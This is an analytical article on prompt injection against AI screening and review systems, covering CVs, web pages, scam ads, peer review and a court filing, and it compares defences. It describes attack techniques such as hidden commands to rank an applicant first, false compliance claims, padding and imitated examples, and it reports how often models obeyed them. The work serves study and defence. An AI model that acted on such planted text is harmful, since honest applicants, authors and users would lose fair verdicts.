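- a true statement that she halved the help desk's backlog, which her referee will confirm
- a claim to be the best candidate the employer will find, with nothing to support it
- a string of symbols that means nothing to people but raises the model's score
- a command to rank her first

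The true statement is evidence, so ranking the applicant higher because of it is correct. The command is clearly an attempt to replace the employer's criteria with the applicant's wishes. If it works, it meets the instruction definition of a jailbreak, and also the broad definition if she didn't deserve the rank. The unsupported claim and the symbols are harder to categorize because neither is an instruction.

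A careful recruiter gives an unsupported claim little weight because anyone can write one. If the model gives it a lot of weight, the applicant gets a rank she has not earned. But the employer invited her to praise herself, and she would probably write the same sentence for a human reader. The boast that Baxi and colleagues tested is slightly more suspect than hers. It is written about "this" candidate in the third person, so it may read like somebody else's assessment. Baxi and colleagues did not test a first-person version, which would have shown whether DeepSeek was responding to the praise or to its apparent source.

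The broad definition is hard to apply to rankings because it requires a wrong verdict. If ten applicants are equally good, no order is wrong, including one that puts a boastful applicant first. The unfairness appears only over many rankings, when each applicant should come first about a tenth of the time but the boastful one comes first far more often.

Emotional pleas fall between boasts and commands. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy, who work for the job site Indeed, added ten texts to CVs and tested them on a system that rates how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria for which the model found no evidence in the CV. Across five models and many prompt designs, the five emotional pleas succeeded in 17% of experiments on average,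 and the five texts that relied on commands, threats or false authority succeeded in 36%.

The two groups' success rates overlapped. A plea about a struggling single parent succeeded in 31% of experiments, while a blunt order to ignore all instructions succeeded in 17%. But every plea also asked for high ratings, and the researchers put all ten texts under a heading that presented them as evaluation instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sympathy. The choice of model mattered more than the type of text. The texts succeeded in 2 of 240 experiments on OpenAI's o4-mini and in 125 of 240 on GPT-4.1 mini.

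Akdemir and Levy think an applicant may openly ask for a fair evaluation, but that she crosses an ethical line if she hides instructions from human reviewers or tries to impose her own preferences on the system. Their standard rules out the command but doesn't clearly rule out the symbols, which are visible and contain no instruction.

### When only the model feels the push

The symbols raise the question of whether an effect on the model that a human reader would not feel is enough to make something a jailbreak. One could measure such an effect by having both the model and careful people score a text before and after the change. If m is the model's score, h the average score from the people, x the original text and x′ the altered one, the unexplained push is

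[m(x′) − m(x)] − [h(x′) − h(x)]

If an added sentence raises the model's score by 1.0 and the people's by 0.2, the unexplained push is 0.8.

The best argument for calling this a jailbreak is that the employer wanted a cheap substitute for a careful reader. Text that changes the model's score but would not sway that reader is not evidence under the employer's criteria. It helps applicants who happen to know the model's quirks, and equally good applicants who don't can lose interviews as a result, whether the trick is a command or a string of symbols. Comparing the model with a careful reader also avoids having to work out how the text affected the model, which the output rarely reveals.

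The best argument against calling these effects jailbreaks is that people produce them all the time without trying. If a judge model gives higher marks to text with italics, a student who has always used italics gets a higher mark than the work deserves. Nobody would call that an attack. The fault lies in the judge, and the developer should correct it for everyone instead of looking for students to blame. The broad definition requires intent, which protects this student but not one who writes a longer answer after hearing that models give long answers higher marks. Students have always tried to please examiners in this way, and it would be odd to call it a jailbreak only because the examiner is a program.

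The second argument is stronger for boasts and style, and the first for meaningless symbols. Text that sways the judge but wouldn't sway people shows that the judge has a weakness, not that the writer did anything wrong. A useful test is whether the writer would have had any reason to include the text if only people were going to read it. An applicant might well boast to a human recruiter, and a student might use italics for a human examiner, but neither would have a reason to add a string of symbols or an order addressed to an AI system.

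This test does not clearly classify the attack by Yang and colleagues. Each of their style changes could have been meant for a human reader, but their program chose the changes by querying the judge up to 25 times. It is also unclear how much the changes would have swayed people. The researchers had a language model compare the answers before and after, found that most kept over 90% of their meaning, and inferred that human evaluators would not notice the manipulation. But two answers can mean the same and still deserve different marks if one is easier to follow. The researchers would need people to score both versions to find out whether the changes fooled the judges or improved the writing.

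## How often people try, and how often it works

Tests on CVs and search results show what planted text can do to a chosen model. They don't show how many people plant it, or whether it has ever got anyone a job. Reports from outside the laboratory often confuse four quantities:

- attempts: texts that someone wrote or altered to get a particular verdict
- attempts that reach a classifier: those that a language model reads when it gives the verdict
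- changed verdicts: cases where the model gives a different verdict because of the attempt
- harm: what the wrong verdict does to someone

Suppose 100 applicants hide a command in their CVs, and 40 of them apply to employers who screen with a language model. The command changes five verdicts, and in two of those cases a better candidate loses an interview. A news story could give the size of the problem as 100, 40, 5 or 2. The number of changed verdicts is

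V = A × r × s

where A is the number of attempts, r the share that reach a classifier, and s the share of those that change the verdict. Here that is 100 × 0.4 × 0.125 = 5. For real systems, researchers have a fair estimate of A for CVs, a rougher one for web pages, and very little on r or s.

### Hidden text in 196,682 CVs

The largest count so far is by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches candidates to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

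The researchers built two detectors for text that software can extract from a PDF but a person reading the page would not see. The rule-based one checks each piece of text for signs such as a font smaller than 4 points or a colour close to the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation or an accident of layout. The image-based one uses a model to compare a picture of each page with the extracted text and identify what appears only in the text.

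Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 of the candidate-matching CVs. The researchers then checked samples by hand:

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

By extrapolation from the samples, about 683 of the 793 CVs that the rule-based detector flagged were real cases, a precision of 86.1%. The image-based detector reached 92.7% but flagged fewer CVs and cost far more to run, so Zhang and colleagues used the rule-based one for the full count. That detector flagged 993 CVs in the candidate-matching set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the applicant-tracking set (0.91%), or 2,030 in all.

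Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't quite support that. If 14% of all flagged CVs are false alarms, the real number is nearer 1,750, or 0.9%, and they checked precision only on the candidate-matching set. Missed cases would raise the number, but a sample of 100 is too small to estimate them well. If 1% of the 61,151 unflagged CVs contained hidden manipulation, there would be about 600 more cases, yet a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). "Roughly 1%" is a fair summary of what the detectors found, but the true figure could be somewhat lower or much higher.

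### Mostly an old trick

In the applicant-tracking set, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching set, the share also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. These figures show a rise followed by a fall, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that such CVs have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. The number of flagged CVs in the matching system kept growing because the total number of CVs grew faster than the rate fell.

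They suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants then grew wary of being caught, but they did not test either explanation. The rate in the applicant-tracking set has now returned to its range from before screening with language models became common. Applicants in 2019 hid lists of skills to fool software that searched for keywords, and most of those who hide text today do the same.

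Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained only data injection, such as a concealed list of skills, an invented job or requirements copied from the advertisement. Commands appeared in 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the candidate-matching set (about 94) and 4.3% in the applicant-tracking set (about 45), or roughly 140 CVs altogether.

All 2,030 CVs may be attempted jailbreaks under the broad definition, but only about 140 are under the instruction definition, so the choice of definition changes the count by a factor of almost 15. Even the 140 include some doubtful cases. For example, a false note saying that the applicant has already been approved doesn't command anything, but Zhang and colleagues count it as an instruction. The broad count would also be lower if some of the hidden lists of skills are true.

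About 60% of the CVs with commands combined several techniques, and most of the rest only asked for a good result. None contained the meaningless strings of symbols that researchers have used to raise scores in the laboratory. The detectors look only for hidden text, so they would have missed any visible symbol strings, boasts or requests to the software.

### Whether hidden text gets anyone an interview

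Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions for the CVs in their study and chose not to test the hidden text on live screening systems, so their figures measure only attempts. Some of the older CVs can't have reached a language model, because employers were still using keyword searches.

Recruitment companies give similar or higher estimates. In an article for the Independent, *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates that 1% of applications contain "resume hacks", including AI prompts. Max Leaming of the staffing company ManpowerGroup reports hidden text in about 10% of the CVs scanned with its new system, and probably in a single-digit percentage overall. Neither company explains how it counted, and ManpowerGroup's figure may include hidden text that isn't an AI prompt.

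The evidence of success is anecdotal. Dodds mentions two jobseekers who told the New York Times that they got more interviews after adding secret prompts. They might have got them anyway, because people who change their CVs often change other things too, such as where they apply. The recruiters Dodds interviewed think the trick rarely works. Leaming said that the odds were "okay" two years earlier but had become incredibly slim. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, pointed out that tracking software usually shows recruiters all the text, including hidden text, and that most recruiters would then refuse to talk to the applicant. Recruiters would naturally like applicants to believe that the trick fails, but they may still be right.

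A rough calculation shows how uncertain the number of successes is. The rule-based detector found commands in about 7 of every 10,000 CVs. Suppose every command reaches a model and works as often as the planted texts did in Akdemir and Levy's tests (2 times in 240 on o4-mini, 125 in 240 on GPT-4.1 mini). Commands would then inflate the ratings of about one CV in 170,000 if all employers used o4-mini, and one in 2,700 if they all used GPT-4.1 mini. Even fewer would change a verdict, because many applicants would pass or fail anyway. Nobody has a comparable success rate for hidden lists of skills, which are more than ten times as common.

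Zhang and colleagues could narrow this range without affecting any applicant. They know which passages are hidden, so they could run each of the 2,030 CVs through an offline copy of a screening system twice, with and without the hidden text, and count how many results differ.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino looked for planted instructions on the open web. They used about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. After they excluded tutorials, news stories and other texts that merely discuss the subject, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

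These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so a few site owners account for much of the total. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 cases, bringing the collection to 15,387. Most of the cases are near copies of one another, and 54 templates cover 95% of them. Many also last, since about two thirds of the Common Crawl pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

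Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, often for defensive reasons. In the full collection, Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 injections as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 as attempts to identify AI programs, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it output nonsense. Some injections belong to more than one group.

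Very few of the injections are meant to get a favourable verdict on a person or a product. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 that promote a job candidate and 502 that demand a positive review, together at most 3.6% of the collection. Another 1,040 promote content or products, usually to influence AI search tools, which resembles manipulating a ranking. The total of 15,387 includes thousands of notices from people who don't want a machine to copy their work, so it isn't a count of attacks on AI systems.

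The researchers report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but they searched for phrases such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions, so a page with a hidden false claim and no command would not have matched. In CVs, that kind of injection outnumbers commands by more than ten to one. If the web is similar, the search missed most injections of this kind, and the 8 pages per million are a count of crude commands in English.

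Even so, commands seem to be much more common in CVs. About 700 CVs per million contain a hidden one, nearly 90 times the rate for web pages. The two studies used different detection methods, so the ratio is only approximate, but a difference in this direction is unsurprising because every applicant wants the software to approve them, while most website owners have nothing to gain from a model's opinion.

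### Whether models follow the instructions they find

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 prompts from the collection on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page, which it received in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the full server response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They read all 5,200 replies to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

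| Format | Instruction followed | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models given plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think the other formats help because they preserve clues that the text is hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible. Plain text loses those clues, so the command looks like any other sentence on the page.

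Many of the errors occurred because the page was too long for the model. A model can't obey instructions in a run that fails, so the errors make the structured formats look safer than they are. But leaving out the failed runs would raise the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and to 0.3% for the full response, and plain text would still be clearly the worst.

The plain-text rate may be too low, because some of the 100 prompts probably never reached the models in those runs. About half of the injections in the collection are in HTTP headers, the information a server sends ahead of a page, and software that extracts the page's text discards them.

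The models in these tests were writing summaries, so none of these figures is an attack success rate for a classifier. Many of the planted instructions asked for something unrelated, such as random numbers or a story. A classifier that may answer only REMOVE or ALLOW couldn't comply with those, but it could easily obey a command to answer ALLOW. The 8% could therefore be too high or too low for classifiers. The result about formats is more likely to apply to them, which is a concern for CV screening because software commonly converts a PDF to plain text before the model reads it.

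### Google's scan of the web

Google searched Common Crawl as well, and published its findings in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Its researchers looked for popular injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged naturally on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to keep AI systems away or get AI assistants to recommend one business over others. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files on the user's machine, but the researchers thought most of these were experiments or jokes by individual site owners.

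The most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The researchers also didn't test whether any AI system had followed the injections, so the rise doesn't show that more attacks succeeded. The data came from Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media, where people would have more reason to try to get past a moderation system.

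The security company Forcepoint published a similar report in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign that some people were using shared tools.

### Advertisements and phishing

The clearest case of an injection aimed at a content filter is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it in December 2025 and described it further in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). The page contained 24 separate injections, hidden in different ways. They were meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, which they presented as already checked by a compliance team. The code had labels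 for the different layers of hiding, and whoever made it evidently expected some layers to fail and hoped that one would get through.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking system in actual use, and it did not show that an AI reviewer had ever read this page. Like the padded script that led Cloudflare to run its experiment, the page proves only that somebody made a serious attempt. Unit 42 rates this kind of attack as high severity, but it bases its ratings on what the attacker wants because it has little information about which attacks succeed.

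It is also unclear how often people try to get past content moderation. Unit 42 gives these attempts' share of the injections it detected as 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart, without giving a total for either figure.

Unit 42 also found a phishing page that posed as the official site of a well-known betting company. Visible text in the footer described it as the only trustworthy source. This was probably an attempt to influence a ranking by getting AI search tools to recommend the page, and again there is no evidence that it worked. There is at least some evidence of phishing attempts reaching a classifier, because a commercial detector gave uncertain results for the altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues mention. But that detector classified images, and uncertain results don't show that it missed the pages.

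### Peer review

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) searched for phrases typical of these instructions and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked for acceptance, two combined these requests, and three gave the model a detailed outline of what to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

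Lin describes the 18 papers as a lower bound. Authors need the hidden text only during review and can delete it before making the paper public, so the search found those who forgot or didn't bother. Some authors claimed to have set a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI. Lin doubts this, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

No one knows whether any of the 18 papers got a better review. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when he asked the model for criticism. Most reviewers would probably ask for a balanced review, which leaves the model more freedom. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a hidden command can raise ratings substantially on some models, but *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) notes that earlier investigations were mostly manual or small and give limited evidence about real reviewing systems.

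The best evidence that hidden text reaches models in real use comes from an attempt to catch peer reviewers using them. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases were chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method detected model use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model.

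In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, about ten times the highest rate in the web study. The instructions themselves may explain the difference. A model can include two odd phrases in a review and still write the review, but it can't summarise a page if it has to replace the summary with random numbers. Training has probably also made models less likely to follow the stock phrases that most websites use. If so, the web study's low rates should not reassure anyone who runs a classifier, because a clever attacker would plant a modest request that fits the task.

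The ICML result doesn't show that hidden text changed a verdict. The organisers meant the phrases to leave a trace, not to alter scores, and Agarwal and colleagues don't say what the reviewers would have recommended without them. But the result gives a minimum for r. In about 1 review in 100, a reviewer who had promised not to use a model gave it the paper and kept enough of its wording for the phrases to appear in the review. An author's hidden command would have reached a model in each of those cases, and in others where the reviewer rewrote the text or had permission to use AI.

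### A court filing

In July 2026 a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court filed motions with hidden instructions, in tiny white type, for any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it and work towards reversing a clerk's decision against him. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. After the judge ordered him to explain himself, the plaintiff hid more text in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video.

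The plaintiff said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were jokes. The judge did not believe him. On August 6 the court withdrew his permission to file electronically but let him continue the case on paper, according to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). Bush and Gray say this is apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

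The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions never reached a classifier and had no effect on any ruling. The judge held that the attempt itself was wrong. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions that earlier in the year a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers who had tried the same thing.

### How detection distorts the counts

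Counts of attempts depend on how researchers look for them, and every method misses some. Searching for phrases finds commands but misses false claims, while comparing a page with its extracted text finds only hidden material. The results can differ a lot. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections they detected were invisible to visitors, while Unit 42 reports that ordinary visible text was the most common method in its data, at 37.8%.

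Careful attackers are also the least likely to appear in any count. The Connecticut plaintiff left gaps on the page that a judge could see, and the 18 authors left their commands in public files. But a detector has nothing to find in a coded advertisement that reads naturally, or in a CV that a program has reworded until it scores well. If such attacks also succeed more often, counting only the crude ones underestimates both how often people try and how often they succeed.

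Other errors make the counts too high. The ICML organisers put a hidden instruction in the reviewers' copy of every paper, so a scan of those copies would have flagged them all. The 2026 NeurIPS conference used a similar trap. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection when he found the same thing in a second paper. Leaming told Dodds that hidden text in a CV may have been added by a recruiter or a CV-sending service rather than the applicant, since some of them earn money when an application succeeds.

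Successful attacks are much harder to count than attempts, because the resulting label looks ordinary. To find one, the classifier's owner has to suspect the text, remove the planted part and run the classifier again. None of the organisations behind these cases has published results from such checks on real decisions, so the absence of confirmed successes is weak evidence that attacks fail.

The harm documented in these cases has fallen mostly on people who planted text, used AI against the rules, or came under suspicion. The plaintiff lost access to electronic filing, ICML rejected 497 papers because of their designated reviewers' conduct, and innocent authors nearly lost a fair review at NeurIPS. Harm from changed verdicts would be harder to see. An honest applicant who loses an interview to somebody with a hidden list of skills has no way of finding out, and the employer may never notice.

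## Defences and what they cost

A developer can protect a classifier at four points: the input text before the model reads it, the rest of the classifier prompt, the model itself, and the way other software uses the answer. Most defences address only one or two weaknesses. They also have drawbacks, usually false alarms, expense or delay, which many studies measure less carefully than the protection.

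### Cleaning the text

The simplest defence is to delete text that is irrelevant to the verdict. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so a classifier looking for malicious code can do without them. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), its report on an experiment with deceptive comments, recommends removing them automatically. This removes every false claim in the comments and takes almost no computing, but it also discards honest explanations that might help a reviewer understand unusual code. An attacker can still put a reassuring claim in a variable's name, so Cloudflare suggests replacing names with neutral ones such as "variable1". The text that a program displays has to stay, because the wording of a fake login page is part of the evidence that it is fake.

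For large scripts, Cloudflare recommends showing the model only the functional code and leaving out standard libraries. This addresses the biggest failure in its experiment, the 12% to 18% detection rate for scripts over 3 MB. But the filtering software then has to identify a library as harmless before the classifier processes it, and an attacker can hide malicious lines in an altered copy of a well-known library. To prevent that, the software would have to compare each library with its published version. Cloudflare gives no before-and-after figures for any of its recommendations.

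Another way to counter dilution is to judge a long text in pieces and flag it if any piece breaks the rule, so that sixteen kind sentences could no longer outweigh one threat. But false alarms add up. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 18% of harmless texts with 20 pieces (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

### Comparing what people see with what software extracts

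A defence that deletes hidden text must first detect it. The recruitment company hireEZ now runs both detectors that Zhang and colleagues built to count manipulated CVs. The rule-based detector sends a language model only the suspicious passages from the about 2% of CVs that trigger a rule, while the image-based detector has to send a model every page of every CV.

The rule-based detector takes 1.35 seconds per CV and costs a hundredth of a cent, while the image-based one takes 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. For 200,000 CVs, that is about $20 against $2,680. An employer can also combine them. The table shows how each choice would have performed on the 62,029 CVs that both detectors processed, estimated from the hand-checked samples. "Known cases" are the roughly 724 real cases that at least one detector found.

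| CV flagged by | CVs flagged | Flags that were correct | Known cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | 793 | 86% | 94% |
| Image-based detector | 602 | 93% | 77% |
| Either | 878 | 82% | 100% |
| Both | 517 | 100% of those checked | 71% |

An employer who wants to reject applicants for hiding text should require both detectors to agree. If the software only deletes the hidden text and assesses the rest, the cheaper detector is enough, because its false alarms are typically decorative text, watermark fragments and odd page headers. Akdemir and Levy prefer to make the attack fail without punishing the applicant, because a third-party tool may have added the text without their permission.

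The image-based detector sometimes flags visible text as hidden, and it tends to time out on CVs of more than 20 pages. Applicants could exploit the time limit by padding their CVs, unless the employer has a rule for files that the detector cannot process.

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained confirmed manipulation. PromptGuard found 5 of these and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 90% of the honest CVs. These programs look for commands, but most applicants who manipulate their CVs hide lists of skills, which read like the rest of a CV. The test can't measure how much better the two new detectors are, because the researchers chose only attacks that both had already caught.

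Neither detector catches visible boasts, visible commands or clever rewording. A developer can keep the page's structure instead of removing hidden text, so that the model has some sign of which text is invisible. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted instructions less often when given the layout as well as the words. However, structured pages are longer, and more of the runs that used them failed.

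### Boundaries and warnings in the prompt

Many developers put tags around the judged text and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. Akdemir and Levy measured how much each part of this defence contributes. They tested each prompt design in 50 experiments, running each of ten manipulative texts on five models. In most of the designs below, the CV arrived in a tool message, the format software uses to return data it has looked up.

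| Prompt design | Successful attacks out of 50 |
|---|---|
| CV in a tool message, no protection | 27 |
| Tags marking the CV as untrusted | 24 |
| Tags, and a warning to treat tagged text only as context | 15 |
| Tags, and a statement that this candidate is trying to manipulate the evaluation | 11 |
| The same, with the statement directly before and after the CV | 6 |
| The same, with the CV in the user's message instead | 2 |

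Tags alone helped very little. The prompt also had to explain what they meant, and putting the warning next to the CV helped. The last two successful attacks were both on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family. All ten texts succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini under its worst design, and none did under its best.

These results look better than they are, because only statistically significant effects counted as successes. Each experiment covered 485 criteria. If Akdemir and Levy corrected for all 1,200 experiments, a text counted as a success only if it cut the share of criteria for which the model found no evidence by about 11 percentage points, for example from 34% to 23%. The experiments would have missed a text that improved the ratings of one applicant in 50.

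The most effective warning accuses every applicant of cheating. It sometimes made o4-mini refuse to answer. Akdemir and Levy saw no downside for the other models, but they did not measure whether the warning made ratings of honest applicants less accurate. They call measuring this a crucial next step. A model warned about cheating might well give applicants less credit for real experience.

Warnings worked far less well for He and colleagues, who told Llama 3.1 8B that the text might contain false claims, extra questions and answers, or hidden harmful statements. No version of the warning reduced the success of false claims by more than 8.8 percentage points, and none had any effect on imitated examples. The largest reduction was 39.4 points, for toxic comments buried in harmless text. On illicit promotion, a long warning placed in two positions lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 14.5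 points. The model was small, which may explain part of the difference. A warning about commands, which the model can ignore, is also easier to act on than a warning that the text may hide something harmful.

He and colleagues also replaced the headings in their prompt with random strings so that an attacker could not copy them. This alone gave no protection against imitated examples, because the model still recognised the pattern. Random tags around the judged text lowered accuracy on illicit promotion by 14 to 20 points.

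A developer can reduce vagueness by asking narrower questions. Cloudflare recommends asking whether a script is phishing, or whether it is a proxy, instead of whether it is abusive. But 13 of its 100 scripts were mainly something else, so those two questions alone could have missed them. More questions would cover those scripts, but they would also require more model calls and create more chances of a false alarm.

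### Labelled attacks as examples

If a prompt contains labelled examples, some of them can be attacks with their true labels. He et al. replaced three or four of the 32 examples in their prompts with texts altered by the attack they wanted to stop. This reduced the drop in recall caused by false claims from 62.2 points to 4.6 on toxic comments, but only from 95.5 to 51.7 on illicit promotion. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 90.4% to 88.0%. Burying lost most of its effect on toxic comments and all or nearly all of it in the other two tasks, but imitated examples worked exactly as well as before.

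The accuracy loss of 2.4 points was measured on a test set in which about half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than on a real site. If all the new errors were false alarms, the false alarm rate rose by 4.8 points. The newspaper, with 900 harmless comments in every 1,000, would wrongly flag 43 more of them, in addition to the 45 it flags already. If all the new errors were misses, it would miss about 5 more abusive comments in every 1,000 comments. He and colleagues report only the change in accuracy, so a developer can't tell whether to expect more false alarms or more misses.

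They then combined attack examples, a warning and random headings. According to the abstract, this combination mitigates all three attacks while reducing accuracy by less than 5 points, but the detailed results don't support this for every task. The table shows those results converted to recall on the attacked texts.

| Task and version of the defence | Accuracy lost | Recall under false claims | Recall under imitated examples | Recall under burying |
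|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, stronger | 11.6 | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Toxic comments, cheaper | 4.2 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, stronger | 11.0 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, cheaper | 7.1 | 30% | 32% | 100% |
| Negative reviews | 2.5 | nearly 100% | 53% | 100% |

Every version that loses less than 5 points still lets through either about half or all of the texts that use imitated examples. The two versions that stop this attack lose 11.0 and 11.6 points.

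The perfect scores for buried texts are suspicious for a different reason. The undefended classifier caught 88% of ordinary toxic comments, yet the defended one caught all of them when they were surrounded by harmless text. The attack examples in the prompt were probably all violations, so the model may have learned to treat padding itself as a sign of a violation. It would then also flag harmless, rambling comments. He and colleagues did not test harmless texts with the same padding. They also used the same methods to make the attack examples and the test attacks, so an attacker using a different style of padding might do better.

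### Training the model, or a detector in front of it

A model can learn to ignore commands in the material it is judging if it is trained on many texts with planted commands and rewarded for carrying on with the original task. Few developers can train a commercial model this way, but they can choose which model to use. Averaged over every prompt design Akdemir and Levy tried, the manipulative texts succeeded in 10% of experiments on GPT-4.1 and in about half of the experiments on the cheaper mini and nano versions. These models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. A model that ignored every planted command would still be vulnerable to rewording and dilution.

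A separate detector can instead remove planted commands before the main model reads the text. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built one to protect AI agents, which read web pages and messages while carrying out a user's request. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each sentence sⱼ, the detector uses two embeddings:

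φ(sⱼ) and φ(q + s) − φ(q + s without sⱼ)

Here q is the user's request, s is the whole text, and φ turns words into an embedding. The second quantity measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the surrounding text. An instruction to transfer money stands out in a restaurant review, but not in a message about an unpaid bill. A small classifier then deletes the sentences that look malicious.

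Liu and colleagues also used adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training material so that the detector learns to recognise them. They altered the attacks either by slightly shifting the embeddings or by having a language model paraphrase the text. Both methods worked about equally well, though paraphrasing interfered slightly less with the agent's normal work. On a standard set of agent tasks, adversarial training could reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks from 8% to zero, but the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks. In banking tasks, attacks succeeded much less often and the agent lost almost no usefulness, while in tasks on the programming site GitHub it lost a lot of usefulness for a small gain in security. The training examples imitated banking, travel and workplace chat, which may partly explain the difference.

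Deleting sentences would be riskier in a comment filter than in an agent. If the detector mistakes an insult for a planted command and deletes it, the classifier receives only the polite remainder and returns ALLOW. The newspaper then publishes the original comment, including the insult. The software should therefore publish only the text the classifier received, or send any comment with deletions to a moderator.

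### Several classifiers

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with safety classifiers checking both requests and answers, because earlier studies had mostly attacked chatbots without them. It used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics, ten known jailbreak methods and six classifiers. An attack counted as a success only if it got past both checks and the answer was harmful.

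They found that at least one of the six classifiers could detect nearly every jailbreak, and concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the danger. That conclusion depends partly on classifiers that flag too much. The table shows how the six performed on requests without a jailbreak.

| Classifier | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
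| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard caught almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless request, so it could not distinguish between them. Of the other detectors, OpenAI's o3 was the best at detecting jailbreaks. It cost about one cent per sample and wrongly flagged one in seven harmless requests. These requests were deliberately difficult, such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so ordinary conversations would cause fewer false alarms.

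A developer has to choose classifiers before knowing which one will catch an attack. Using several together changes both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of violations and flag 5% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent. If either can block a text, they miss only 1% of violations but block nearly 10% of harmless texts. If a text is blocked only when both flag it, false alarms fall to 0.25% but misses rise to 19%. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model, so a second one usually helps less than this.

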